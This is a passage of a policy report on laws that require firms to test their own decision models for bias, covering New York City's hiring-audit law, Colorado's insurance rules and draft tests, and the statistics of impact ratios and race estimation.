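# What happens when a regulator requires firms to statistically test their own models

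## What the testing laws require and which parts are in force

Several laws in the United States require companies to check their own decision-making software for bias. In New York City, an employer that screens job applicants with an algorithm must first have an auditor compare how the algorithm treats men and women and people of different races. In Colorado, insurers that use credit scores, purchasing habits and similar data in predictive models must maintain a governance system meant to detect racial discrimination. Neither government tests the software itself. In this report, "firm-run testing" means testing by the regulated firm or by an auditor it chooses and pays.

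When a firm runs or buys the test of its own model, the work falls to the party that holds the data and understands the model. The firm also pays for the test, and a city agency doesn't need to employ its own statisticians. But the firm has the most to lose from a bad result, and it often controls which data the tester sees, which raises the question of what a regulator learns from such a test. A similar question applies to developers of advanced AI, who do much of the testing of whether their own models could help someone cause severe harm.

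New York's audit requirement is in force but sets no pass mark. Colorado's governance rule is also in force, but as of the state's latest bulletin, from June 2026, Colorado had not adopted the statistical test the rule refers to.

### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

Both laws borrow from an older idea in employment law called disparate impact, or adverse impact. A practice has a disparate impact when it is neutral on its face but produces markedly worse outcomes for a protected group, such as a race or a sex. The Parsons Behle law firm memo *DOJ issues opinion stating EEOC disparate impact guidelines are unconstitutional* (2026) gives the example of a job requirement to lift 100 pounds, which may exclude far more women than men. Regardless of the employer's intent, the requirement is unlawful unless business necessity justifies it. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate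 impact’ policies* (2026) traces the doctrine to the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in Griggs v. Duke Power Co. Congress wrote it into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, in 1991.

Measuring disparate impact in hiring starts with the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants whom the tool advances or recommends. The impact ratio then compares groups:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

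Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a screening tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. The men have the highest selection rate, so their ratio is 1.

A US rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. In the example, the ratio for women is exactly 0.8. If the tool had advanced 39 of them, the ratio would have been 0.78, below the threshold. The rule comes from the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which have been in effect since 1978, as the law firm Felhaber's bulletin *U.S. Department of Justice “Declares” EEOC’s Disparate-Impact Framework Unconstitutional* notes. A ratio below 0.8 is a reason to look closer, and an employer with a ratio of 0.7 can still argue business necessity.

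### New York City's hiring law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers and employment agencies from screening candidates with an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The City Council passed the law in November 2021, and it took effect on January 1, 2023. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the agency in charge, set the start of enforcement for July 5, 2023, according to its web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, where people can also file complaints.

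The statute defines an AEDT broadly, as software built on machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that issues a score, classification or recommendation and substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion. DCWP's final rule narrows "substantially assist or replace" to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment. A company whose recruiters treat the score as one of several equally weighted considerations therefore falls outside the law. The company decides for itself whether a tool is exempt, and the law does not require it to register the tool or explain that decision to anyone.

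The law also applies only if the job is tied to an office in the city, at least part of the time, or the employment agency is located there. It covers screening at any stage, including a first sift of résumés, but only of people who have applied for a specific position. Software that searches a résumé bank or selects people to invite to apply needs no audit, though it can shape the applicant pool before the audited tool is used.

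An auditor is independent if they were not involved in using, developing or distributing the tool, do not work for the employer or the vendor during the audit, and have no direct or material indirect financial interest in either. DCWP does not keep a list of approved auditors. A vendor may commission an audit of its own product and coordinate the data collection, and many employers can then rely on that audit, but each employer remains legally responsible.

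The auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, so that Black women, for example, are a separate group. For tools that score applicants without selecting anyone, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and computes each group's "scoring rate", the share of its members who score above that median. A group's impact ratio is then its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group. If a group makes up less than 2% of the data, the auditor may exclude it from the impact ratio calculations but must justify the exclusion and still report the group's size and rate.

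The city normally requires the audit to use historical data, meaning records from real use of the tool. An employer may rely on an audit that pools records from several jobs or employers if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. According to DCWP's FAQ, the contributing companies need not have hired for the same kind of position. If there are too few historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead, but DCWP has not defined statistical significance or specified what test data are acceptable. Auditors may not infer an applicant's race or sex from other information, so people who decline to state theirs are excluded from the ratios and reported only as a count of unknowns.

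Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on the employment section of its website or link to one there. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of people in each group, their selection or scoring rates, the impact ratios and the number of people whose group is unknown. The employer must keep the summary posted for at least six months after it last uses the tool. It must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before the tool assesses them, and tell them which qualifications or characteristics the tool will consider. A general notice on the employer's website is enough. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, if one is available, but this law doesn't require the employer to offer one.

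The penalties are small. A first violation costs at most $500, and each later one costs between $500 and $1,500. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so using an unaudited tool for thirty days could cost up to about $44,000, plus any penalties for missing notices.

These penalties apply only when an audit, summary or notice is missing, regardless of the audit's results. In its answers to employers, the City of New York says the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". An example in the final rule involves a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", on which 75% of Hispanic men but only 25% of Asian women score above the median. The Asian women's impact ratio is 0.33, far below four-fifths. Local Law 144 would allow an employer to publish that figure and keep using the tool. The tool could still violate federal, state or city discrimination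 statutes, and DCWP refers complaints of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

The law is best read as a disclosure rule. It requires firms to publish a number and relies on others, such as applicants, journalists, lawyers or other agencies, to act on it.

### Colorado's insurance law

Colorado, by contrast, started with a prohibition. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021) forbids insurers to discriminate unfairly on grounds including race, ethnic origin, sex, religion, disability and gender identity. It specifically addresses external consumer data and information sources (ECDIS), the state's term for information that insurers use to supplement or replace traditional underwriting factors. Examples include credit scores, social media habits, home ownership and court records.

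The act's definition of unfair discrimination requires more than an impact ratio. An insurer's use of outside data meets the definition only if the data correlate with a protected trait, their use leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for the group, and that outcome exceeds "the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", which includes losses and costs. If one group pays higher premiums but brings proportionately higher claims, the gap may be lawful. A tester in Colorado would therefore need to know something about risk as well as outcomes, whereas a New York auditor can do the required arithmetic without checking whether the tool predicts good work.

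But the act leaves the details of testing to the state's insurance commissioner, who must consult interested parties and then adopt rules for each type of insurance. The rules must set out how an insurer may demonstrate "to the extent practicable" that it has tested for unfair discrimination, and must allow insurers a reasonable period to fix a discriminatory model. The act does not require insurers to ask customers their race, so insurers can lack the most basic data needed to test for racial discrimination.

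The first rule under the act was Regulation 10-1-1, which the commissioner adopted in September 2023 for life insurers. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) extended it to private car insurers and health benefit plans from October 15, 2025, a date confirmed by the division's *Notice of Adoption*. The rule governs management and requires the board or one of its committees to oversee the use of ECDIS. The insurer must keep a version-controlled inventory of its data sources and models, watch for model drift (a decline in a model's performance as conditions change), handle consumer complaints, document how it picks vendors and review the whole framework every year. It remains responsible for models it buys from vendors. The regulation is narrower than the act because its framework covers only racial discrimination.

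Insurers covered by the framework file a yearly report of at most ten pages, in which an officer attests to compliance. An insurer that cannot attest must submit a corrective action plan. Sanctions can range from civil penalties to loss of a license, which is much heavier than any penalty in New York's law. The act makes these filings confidential, exempts them from open-records requests and subpoenas, and bars their use as evidence in private lawsuits. The commissioner may still use them in regulatory action and may publish aggregated or de-identified data.

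Section 5.A.11 requires an insurer to document any quantitative testing "conducted pursuant to requirements established by the Division", including the method, the assumptions, the results and the steps taken to address discriminatory outcomes. Those requirements are still missing. The Division released a draft of them for comment on September 27, 2023, six days after adopting the governance rule, according to Locke Lord's *Colorado Exposes Draft Life Insurance AI Data Testing Regulations for Unfair Discrimination* (2023). The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* covered only life insurance underwriting. It would have required insurers to estimate each applicant's race from name and location, a kind of inference that New York forbids, using a method called Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG). Insurers would then have had to look for racial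 gaps in approvals and premiums, trace larger gaps to particular variables and fix whatever they found.

The draft set April 1, 2024 as the date for the first test reports. That date passed without a final rule, and life insurers asked the Division what to write under section 5.A.11 when no test existed. The Division replied with a bulletin in October 2024 and reissued it a year later. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) waived the testing description only for life insurers' reports due in December 2024 and December 2025, and the Division expected later reports to include one. The Division extended the waiver when it reissued the bulletin again on June 10, 2026, three weeks before the first full reports from car and health insurers were due. According to *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, a summary by the compliance firm ResourcePro, the waiver now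 covers life, car and health insurers and lasts, for each line of business, until the Division formally adopts testing regulations. No adoption was known as of early December 2026.

More than five years after the act, no Colorado insurer has had to run a bias test using a method set by the state, or to describe one in its annual report. The regulation on its own is easy to misread as a testing mandate already in operation. A summary by the Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body for actuaries, says it "mandates quantitative testing" for racial discrimination, but adds that the detailed guidance is still pending. Insurers do have to keep processes that ensure their models are "documented, tested, and validated", and some may well run racial comparisons on their own initiative. Colorado's experience therefore shows what a regulator considered requiring and how long the process can take,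 but not yet what firms find when they comply.

### Colorado's general AI law and other states' insurance rules

Colorado's insurance act is separate from the state's better-known general AI law, Senate Bill 24-205 of 2024, which legislators replaced before it took effect. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official summary of the new act, the governor signed the replacement on May 14, 2026, and its main duties begin on January 1, 2027. The new act covers technology that materially influences decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care and similar matters. Firms that use such technology will have to notify people, explain an adverse decision within 30 days, let them correct wrong personal data and offer human review. The attorney general enforces the act and, until 2030, must give firms 60 days to fix any violation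 that can be fixed.

Colorado's rewrite removed the part of the law closest to testing. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) lists risk assessment programs, impact assessments and the duty to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination among the requirements that the legislature dropped. From January, Coloradans rejected with the help of an algorithm can learn something about their own case. But the new act, as its official summary describes it, does not require anyone to check whether the algorithm rejects one group more often than another.

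Even the disclosure duties remain unsettled. In October 2026 the attorney general's department was still taking comments on an interim draft of the rules. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected that the final rules would arrive shortly before the effective date and asked for a grace period of at least twelve months (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The department had offered only to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adjust.

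Other states have mostly taken a looser approach to insurers. Many have adopted a 2023 model bulletin from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body through which state regulators coordinate. The Casualty Actuarial Society calls the bulletin principles-based and contrasts it with Colorado's specific requirements on outside data and race. The NAIC is also piloting a tool for regulators to evaluate insurers' AI systems. Nine states, including Colorado and Connecticut, had volunteered by February 2026, according to NOLHGA (2026), the national association of life and health insurance guaranty funds. The NAIC later widened the pilot's scope, as Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reports. Unlike a test designed by the firm, a shared tool gives the regulator at least some say in the questions.

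Connecticut may go further. *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026) reported on December 4 that the state had proposed continuing tests of insurers' AI and mechanisms to halt the AI's unauthorized actions. The proposal is not yet binding, and Colorado's experience since 2021 is a reason not to count it as a testing regime until the detailed rules exist.

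### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The federal government was abandoning disparate impact while these states and New York City were building on it. In April 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14281 directed agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the order led the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to drop the theory.

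At the request of the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion on June 9, 2026, finding that the Uniform Guidelines and related EEOC guidance rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The department's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* argues that the guidelines "pressured employers to engage in racial discrimination". An employer who faces liability for unequal outcomes regardless of intent has a reason to manage those outcomes by race. Defenders of disparate-impact doctrine can answer that a gap alone does not make an employer liable, because business necessity is a defense, and that an employer can respond to a bad ratio by replacing an irrelevant requirement without treating any applicant differently by race.

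Lawyers who advise employers agree that the opinion has limited legal effect. Reed Smith's *DOJ shifts stance on disparate impact* says it is not "a change in the law" on its own. Epstein Becker Green's *The death of disparate impact* adds that it binds only the EEOC, which asked for it. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that Title VII stands as Congress amended it in 1991, and that private plaintiffs can still sue under it and under state law.

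Other agencies have since taken the same position. The EEOC voted to propose ending the reports in which employers disclose their workforce demographics, a requirement that Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports* describes as decades old. *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied* (Morrissette, 2026), an opinion article against the move, dates the vote to July 21, 2026. In August the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, said it would no longer bring discrimination cases that rest on disparate impact, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. By October the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to rescind its guidelines on avoiding unintended discrimination in hiring, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports.

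None of this repeals Local Law 144, but it affects the law in three ways. The city takes its race and sex categories from the federal workforce report, so if that report ended, the city's rule would refer to a form that employers no longer file. Rescinding the Uniform Guidelines would not remove the impact ratio, because DCWP wrote the formula into its own rule, but the 0.8 benchmark might lose its official status, since the city never adopted a benchmark. The city also left the consequences of a bad audit to discrimination law, and federal agencies have now largely withdrawn from this kind of case, leaving enforcement mainly to private plaintiffs and state and city enforcers.

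Bloomberg Government reports that the opinion can complicate employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. A New York employer with a covered tool must test anyway, because city law requires the racial comparison every year. The harder legal question is now how to respond to a low ratio, since doing nothing invites a private lawsuit and making an adjustment by race could invite a federal one.

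The table compares the two laws as they stood in early December 2026. The Colorado draft has its own row because no insurer has had to follow it.

| Mandate | Who tests | What is prescribed | Who sees the result | What follows a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 (in force) | An independent auditor, whom the employer or vendor hires | Yearly selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex, race and both combined; no pass mark | The public, through a summary on the employer's website | Nothing under this law; other discrimination laws may apply |
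| Colorado, Regulation 10-1-1 (in force; testing description waived) | The insurer, under its own governance framework | Oversight, inventory, monitoring and documentation; no bias-test method yet | The Division of Insurance, in confidence | A corrective action plan if the insurer cannot attest to compliance; sanctions for breaches |
| Colorado, draft testing rule of 2023 (not adopted) | The life insurer | Yearly comparison of approvals and premiums by estimated race | The Division of Insurance | The insurer would have to fix the cause and retest as needed |

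## What the prescribed statistics can and cannot detect

New York City's audits compare groups' selection rates when a tool selects applicants. When a tool only scores applicants, auditors compare scoring rates under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). A group's scoring rate is the share of its members who score above the sample median. Because the median splits the sample in half, the ratio between groups' scoring rates is the one an employer would produce by advancing the top half of its applicants. Many employers are far more selective. The hospital system NYU Langone Health reported 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in one fiscal year, or about 29 for each, in a comment on the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* page.

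### When the employer's cutoff is not the median

Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, constructed pairs of score distributions that look perfectly equal at the median and very unequal elsewhere. In one pair, both groups have bell-shaped scores centered on 50, but group A's scores cluster tightly while group B's spread out. Suppose the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 6 for group A and 14 for group B. Half of each group scores above 50, so an auditor would report an impact ratio of 1 for both. The shares above other cutoffs are very different:

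| Employer's cutoff | Group A above it | Group B above it | Impact ratio of the worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 91% | 72% | 0.79 (group B) |
| 50 (the median) | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 60 | 5% | 24% | 0.20 (group A) |
| 65 | 0.6% | 14% | 0.04 (group A) |

If both groups had the same number of applicants, an employer that interviewed everyone who scored above 60 would interview about five people from group B for each one from group A. In another of the paper's pairs, the two groups have the same scores in the lower half, but in the upper half one group's scores peak at 70 and the other's at 80. The whole gap is therefore above the median, and an employer with many applicants chooses from that range.

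Real scores may be less awkward. Filippi and colleagues, who worked at the London company Holistic AI, also had scores for 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company. The company had trained ten models and used a cutoff of 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Checking each model by gender and by ethnicity gave 20 comparisons. In 16 of them, the median formula and the company's real cutoff agreed on which groups fell below 0.8. The other four, all by ethnicity, were these:

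| Model and group | Ratio at the median | Ratio at the real cutoff | Average ratio over all cutoffs | Share of cutoffs with a ratio of at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor 1, Black candidates | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.761 | 50% |
| Predictor 2, Asian candidates | 0.799 | 0.912 | 0.829 | 50% |
| Predictor 3, two or more races | 0.852 | 0.746 | 0.828 | 65% |
| Predictor 5, two or more races | 0.879 | 0.775 | 0.839 | 66% |

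The median formula missed a ratio below 0.8 in three cases and falsely indicated one for Predictor 2. One of the three misses, for Predictor 1, involved a trivial difference, so only two of the 20 comparisons are evidence of serious masking. But the company's cutoff was in the middle of the scale, where the researchers had expected little disagreement. Disagreement could be greater at a company that advances only its top tenth of candidates, because its cutoff would be much further from the median.

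The last two columns hold the paper's proposed replacements. Let r(p) be a group's impact ratio when the employer rejects the lowest-scoring share p of all applicants, and let π(p) be a weight for how likely that share is. Then:

AucDI = ∫₀¹ r(p) π(p) dp

PfDI = ∫₀¹ 1[r(p) ≥ 0.8] π(p) dp

AucDI is the average impact ratio over all cutoffs. PfDI is the probability that a randomly chosen cutoff yields a ratio of at least 0.8, because the bracketed term equals 1 when the ratio reaches 0.8 and 0 otherwise.

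Both measures require someone to choose the weights. Filippi and colleagues used equal weights, which treat rejecting 5% of applicants as being as likely as rejecting 95%. A firm free to choose its own weights could pick ones that make its tool look better. The pass mark is also arbitrary, and at very high cutoffs so few people remain that the ratios become erratic.

The replacements don't do especially well on the company's data either. With a pass mark of 0.8, AucDI misses both serious cases, Predictors 3 and 5. PfDI catches them but also flags Asian candidates under Predictor 2, even though their ratio at the real cutoff was 0.91. The paper recommends the ordinary selection ratio when the cutoff is known, and several measures together when it isn't. A vendor whose clients use different cutoffs would then need a separate calculation for each client.

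Holistic AI warned the city about the problem of two-peaked score distributions in a January 2023 comment, when the median formula was still a proposal. The department had already dropped a formula based on average scores, which Filippi and colleagues found almost never flagged anything, but it kept the median in the final rule.

### Small samples and the 2% exclusion

Holistic AI's comment also raised small samples. An impact ratio carries no information about how many people stand behind it. A common way to check whether a gap could be chance is the two-proportion z-test, which divides the gap by the variation that chance alone would produce:

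z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their sizes, and p is the selection rate for everyone together. A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 corresponds to a p-value under 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the tool treated both groups alike. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women:

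| Applicants | Selected | Impact ratio for women | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 men, 20 women | 10 men, 7 women | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| 2,000 men, 2,000 women | 1,000 men, 700 women | 0.70 | 9.6 | below one in a billion |

The ratio is the same in both rows, but only the larger sample is good evidence against the tool. If a tool gave each of the 40 applicants a 50% chance of selection regardless of sex, the ratio would still fall below 0.8 for one sex or the other about 46% of the time. With 4,000 applicants, it almost never would. In a large sample, though, a difference can be statistically significant even when the ratio is well above four-fifths. Selection rates of 50% and 45% among 4,000 applicants give a ratio of 0.90 and a p-value of about 0.002.

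New York's rule doesn't require a significance test of the gaps between groups. In one of the department's worked examples, a résumé-screening tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women. Their impact ratio is 0.789, the only one below 0.8. If the tool had selected one more of them, the ratio would have been 0.90.

Those 17 women made up less than 1% of the data, so the auditor could have left them out of the impact ratios under the 2% exclusion. A reader could still have calculated the missing ratio from their published selection rate.

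But a group's share of the data is a poor substitute for its sample size. Among 100,000 applicants, an auditor may exclude a group of 1,900 people (1.9%), even though the margin of error on its selection rate would be only about two percentage points. In the department's "culture fit" example, which has 168 applicants, the auditor must include a group of four because it makes up 2.4% of the data. Three of these four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men scored above the median, which ties the group for the highest rate. If the fourth had too, every other group's ratio would have fallen by about a quarter.

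Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, want the city to drop the 2% exclusion. They work for Eticas.ai, a company that sells bias audits and auditing software. Using 2020 census figures for New York, they show that Native Americans are about 0.2% of the population and Pacific Islanders about 0.04%, so auditors can routinely leave out groups that the law is meant to protect. People of two or more races are about 3.4% of the city, enough to stay in the comparison by race, but the men and women in that group each make up less than 2%. Ending the exclusion would restore the ratios for these groups but would not make them more reliable. Reporting a count and a margin of error with every ratio would be more useful.

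The two auditors also object that the law does not say where or when the data must come from. They suspect from the demographics in some published audits that the applicants were not New Yorkers. They would limit audits to the past 12 months and to hiring relevant to the city, which would make the figures more relevant but shrink the samples. Employers already pool data from several jobs to get enough records, and pooling can hide gaps within a single job.

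### Why the four-fifths rule is not the legal test

The department describes its calculations as consistent with the federal Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. But the guidelines qualify the ratio in ways that New York's rule does not. A ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the gap is not statistically significant. A ratio of 0.8 or higher may still count if the gap is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged some groups from applying. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the guidelines allow evidence from a longer period or from similar use of the selection procedure elsewhere.

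*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) argues that computer scientists have mistaken this rule of thumb for the law. A ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact. Courts give more weight to significance tests, but these also require judgment. With two groups, the chi-square test is equivalent to the z-test above, but it can disagree with Fisher's exact test, which is suited to small samples. In a 2016 case against San Francisco, the two sides' experts reached opposite conclusions because one used the chi-square test and the other used Fisher's.

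A plaintiff must also choose the right population for comparison. For firefighters serving Brooklyn, it could be the residents of Brooklyn or of the whole city. New York's audits count only people who applied, so they leave out anyone discouraged by the job advertisement. After the statistical comparison, there are still questions of cause, business necessity, and whether the employer could have used a less discriminatory method.

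Watkins and colleagues found that six of the seven software toolkits they surveyed had a suggested threshold of 80%. One, Aequitas, would give a "pass" to a group whose result was between 80% and 125% of the reference group's, even on measures other than selection rates. An employer could easily mistake that label for legal clearance, though it reflects only a ratio between two groups' results. Watkins and colleagues focus on courts and set aside the rule's use by enforcement agencies, where it has mattered more. Federal agencies are now abandoning the guidelines, so the courts' approach is more relevant to an employer in New York.

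### Colorado's draft tests, step by step

Colorado's insurance regulator tried to build some of this statistical caution into its 2023 draft, which it has not adopted. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*, the draft numbered 10-2-xx, would have required life insurers to take these steps:

1. Estimate whether each applicant is Hispanic, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, or White, from name and location. The draft has no category for Native Americans.
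2. Test approvals with a logistic regression, which models a yes-or-no outcome using several factors at once. The insurer may control for policy type, face amount (the sum insured), age, gender and tobacco use. If a group's approval rate differs from that of White applicants with a p-value below 0.05, the insurer checks the size of the gap. A gap of five percentage points or more leads to step 4.
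3. Test premiums per $1,000 of face amount with a linear regression, using the same control variables and the same p-value. If there is a significant difference, the insurer checks whether the group's premium is at least 5% above the average for all policies. If so, this too leads to step 4.
4. Look for the variables responsible. The insurer fits one model with all its underwriting variables and a second that adds estimated race. If the coefficient of any external variable differs between the two, the draft deems that variable unfairly discriminatory.
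5. Fix the problem, retest as needed and report the results to the Division every year.

Because the draft tests for statistical significance first, a small insurer could stop testing early despite a large gap. If it approved 95% of 200 White applicants and 85% of 20 Black applicants, the gap would be ten points, twice the draft's threshold, but a simple z-test would give a p-value of about 0.07. The American Academy of Actuaries (2023), a professional association, warned the Division that smaller companies may not have enough applications from each race. The draft would have eased this problem by combining each year's applications with earlier ones, but the older records would also dilute the effect of a recent change to the model.

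The five-point threshold can also miss large relative differences in rejection rates. If an insurer approves 95% of White applicants and 91% of Black applicants, the gap is four points and testing ends, however large the sample. Yet the insurer has rejected Black applicants at almost twice the rate of White applicants (9% versus 5%). The four-fifths rule, applied to approvals, would miss this as well, because 91 ÷ 95 is 0.96, which is above the rule's 0.8 cutoff.

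The choice of control variables matters as much as the thresholds. The Academy noted that the list of controls omitted health history. If applicants from one group have more serious illnesses on average, a gap can appear even when the insurer treats equally ill applicants alike. Controlling for too much can hide a real gap. If an insurer controlled for credit score, the test would miss any racial gap that credit scores had caused, even though credit scores are among the data the law covers.

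The variable test in step 4 is the weakest part of the draft. Its logic is that if a credit score predicts denials partly by standing in for race, adding race to the model should take over some of its predictive work and change its coefficient. But as the Academy pointed out, adding a variable to a regression often changes the coefficients of those already there. In the linear model for premiums, with race as a single yes-or-no variable, the change is exactly:

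coefficient without race − coefficient with race = g × d

Here g is the coefficient of race in the larger model, and d is the coefficient of the external variable in a regression that predicts race from all the underwriting variables. The change is zero only if g or d is exactly zero, which almost never happens in real data. In the logistic model for approvals, the external variable's coefficient can change even if the variable is uncorrelated with race. The draft sets no minimum size for the change, so a shift from 0.412 to 0.411 would count as a change.

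The missing health data makes this problem worse. A gap caused by differences in health could send an insurer to step 4, where nearly every external variable would fail, including those that contributed nothing to the gap. The 2021 act counts an outcome as unfair only if it exceeds what losses and costs can justify, but none of the tests compares the gap with claims or deaths.

### The life insurers' counter-proposal

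The American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), the industry's trade association, presented its own version of the testing rule on June 17, 2024, according to *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, 2025). The American Academy of Actuaries (2024) described the ACLI's version in a letter that July. Like the Division's draft, the ACLI's version began with a screening test, then identified the variables contributing to a gap, and then turned to remedies. But it let insurers choose how to infer race, with guidance from frequently asked questions that the Division would publish.

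The ACLI had long wanted more latitude. InsuranceNewsNet's *Colorado rule bars AI, data discrimination in life insurance* reported that its senior actuary, Brian Bayerle, had called an earlier Colorado draft "extremely prescriptive" and argued that the amount of information it required would not produce useful analysis. After a public meeting with the ACLI in September 2024, the American Academy of Actuaries (2024) agreed with participants that premiums are generally a poor outcome to test, because many factors outside the models help set them. That is a fair reason not to blame a model for a price gap, but testing approvals alone would not show whether some groups pay more for the same cover.

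The actuaries liked the flexibility, but in July they questioned whether the process needed to start with a regression and whether Colorado had enough life insurance applications to produce a statistically significant result. In September they were still asking the ACLI to address sample size.

An insurer that can choose its method of inferring race can try several and report the most favorable result. Letting insurers choose also makes their results harder for the regulator to compare. The Academy supported using several methods to show a range of results, which would help if insurers had to report the whole range.

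### Questions that selection rates cannot answer

Neither New York's ratios nor Colorado's approval test shows whether a model makes good predictions. A tool that picked applicants by lottery would have impact ratios close to 1 in a large sample but would be useless for hiring. A tool with a low ratio might still measure a skill that the job requires.

Error rates can also differ between groups when selection rates are equal. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 60 in each group are qualified. The tool selects 50 men, all of them qualified, and 50 women, only 25 of them qualified. The impact ratio is 1, but a qualified man has an 83% chance of selection and a qualified woman has a 42% chance. An auditor needs to know which applicants were qualified to detect this difference, and employers mostly learn that only about the people they hire.

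A ratio for one model also doesn't show whether a less discriminatory model was available. Watkins and colleagues note that lending regulators may ask a bank for evidence that its model is the least discriminatory of those that deliver enough value. The ten models that Filippi and colleagues examined suggest that ratios may differ widely between models. At the company's real cutoff, the ratio for Black candidates was 0.70 under Predictor 3 and 1.00 under Predictor 2. But the researchers had no data on job performance, so they could not check whether Predictor 2 predicted it well.

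New York's audits also lack a human baseline. One commenter on the city's draft rule complained that recruiters may scan a CV for ten seconds, decide by gut feeling and leave no record of why. The law doesn't require a ratio for human recruiters, so a tool's published ratio of 0.75 could be better or worse than theirs.

There is still a good case for the simple ratio. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino call it limited and misleading as a sole measure of fairness, but accept that it has the advantage of not needing data on who was truly qualified. An auditor can calculate it as soon as a tool has screened enough people. It is hard to misread as long as nobody treats 0.8 as a legal pass mark, and it gives the firm little room to choose a convenient statistical model. Anyone with the published counts of applicants and selections can recalculate it, whereas checking AucDI or Colorado's regressions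 would require individual records. The city could keep this advantage and still address much of the objection to its median formula by having auditors publish each group's share in the top quarter and top tenth of scores as well as the top half.

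## Estimating race when firms do not record it

Every comparison in New York's audits and Colorado's draft depends on knowing which group each person belongs to, but many firms have no record of this. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) explain in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* that US law bars lenders from asking the race of people who apply for credit cards, car loans or student loans, although mortgage lenders do collect it. They add that health plans lack the data for most of their members because collecting it is expensive and because some people fear that an honest answer will lead to discrimination. Colorado's 2021 act does not require insurers to ask about race.

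The Colorado Division of Insurance's 2023 draft would have required life insurers to estimate race by applying BIFSG to everyone who had applied since the insurer began using external data. The tests would have covered all of these applicants, but BIFSG would have placed an unknown number of them in the wrong group. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), rules out inferred data. This avoids such errors but leaves out applicants who don't report their race.

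### How BIFSG works

BIFSG starts from Bayes' rule, which turns the question "how common is this name among Black people?" into "how likely is a person with this name to be Black?" For a race r, surname s, first name f and place of residence g:

P(r | s, f, g) = P(s, f, g | r) P(r) ÷ Σ P(s, f, g | r′) P(r′)

The sum runs over all the races. No census table shows how common each combination of surname, first name and neighborhood is within each race, so the method assumes that the three are independent once race is known:

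P(s, f, g | r) = P(s | r) P(f | r) P(g | r)

By Bayes' rule again, P(s | r) P(r) equals P(r | s) P(s). The term P(s) is the same for every race, so it cancels, which leaves the form that Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give:

P(r | s, f, g) = P(r | s) P(f | r) P(g | r) ÷ Σ P(r′ | s) P(f | r′) P(g | r′)

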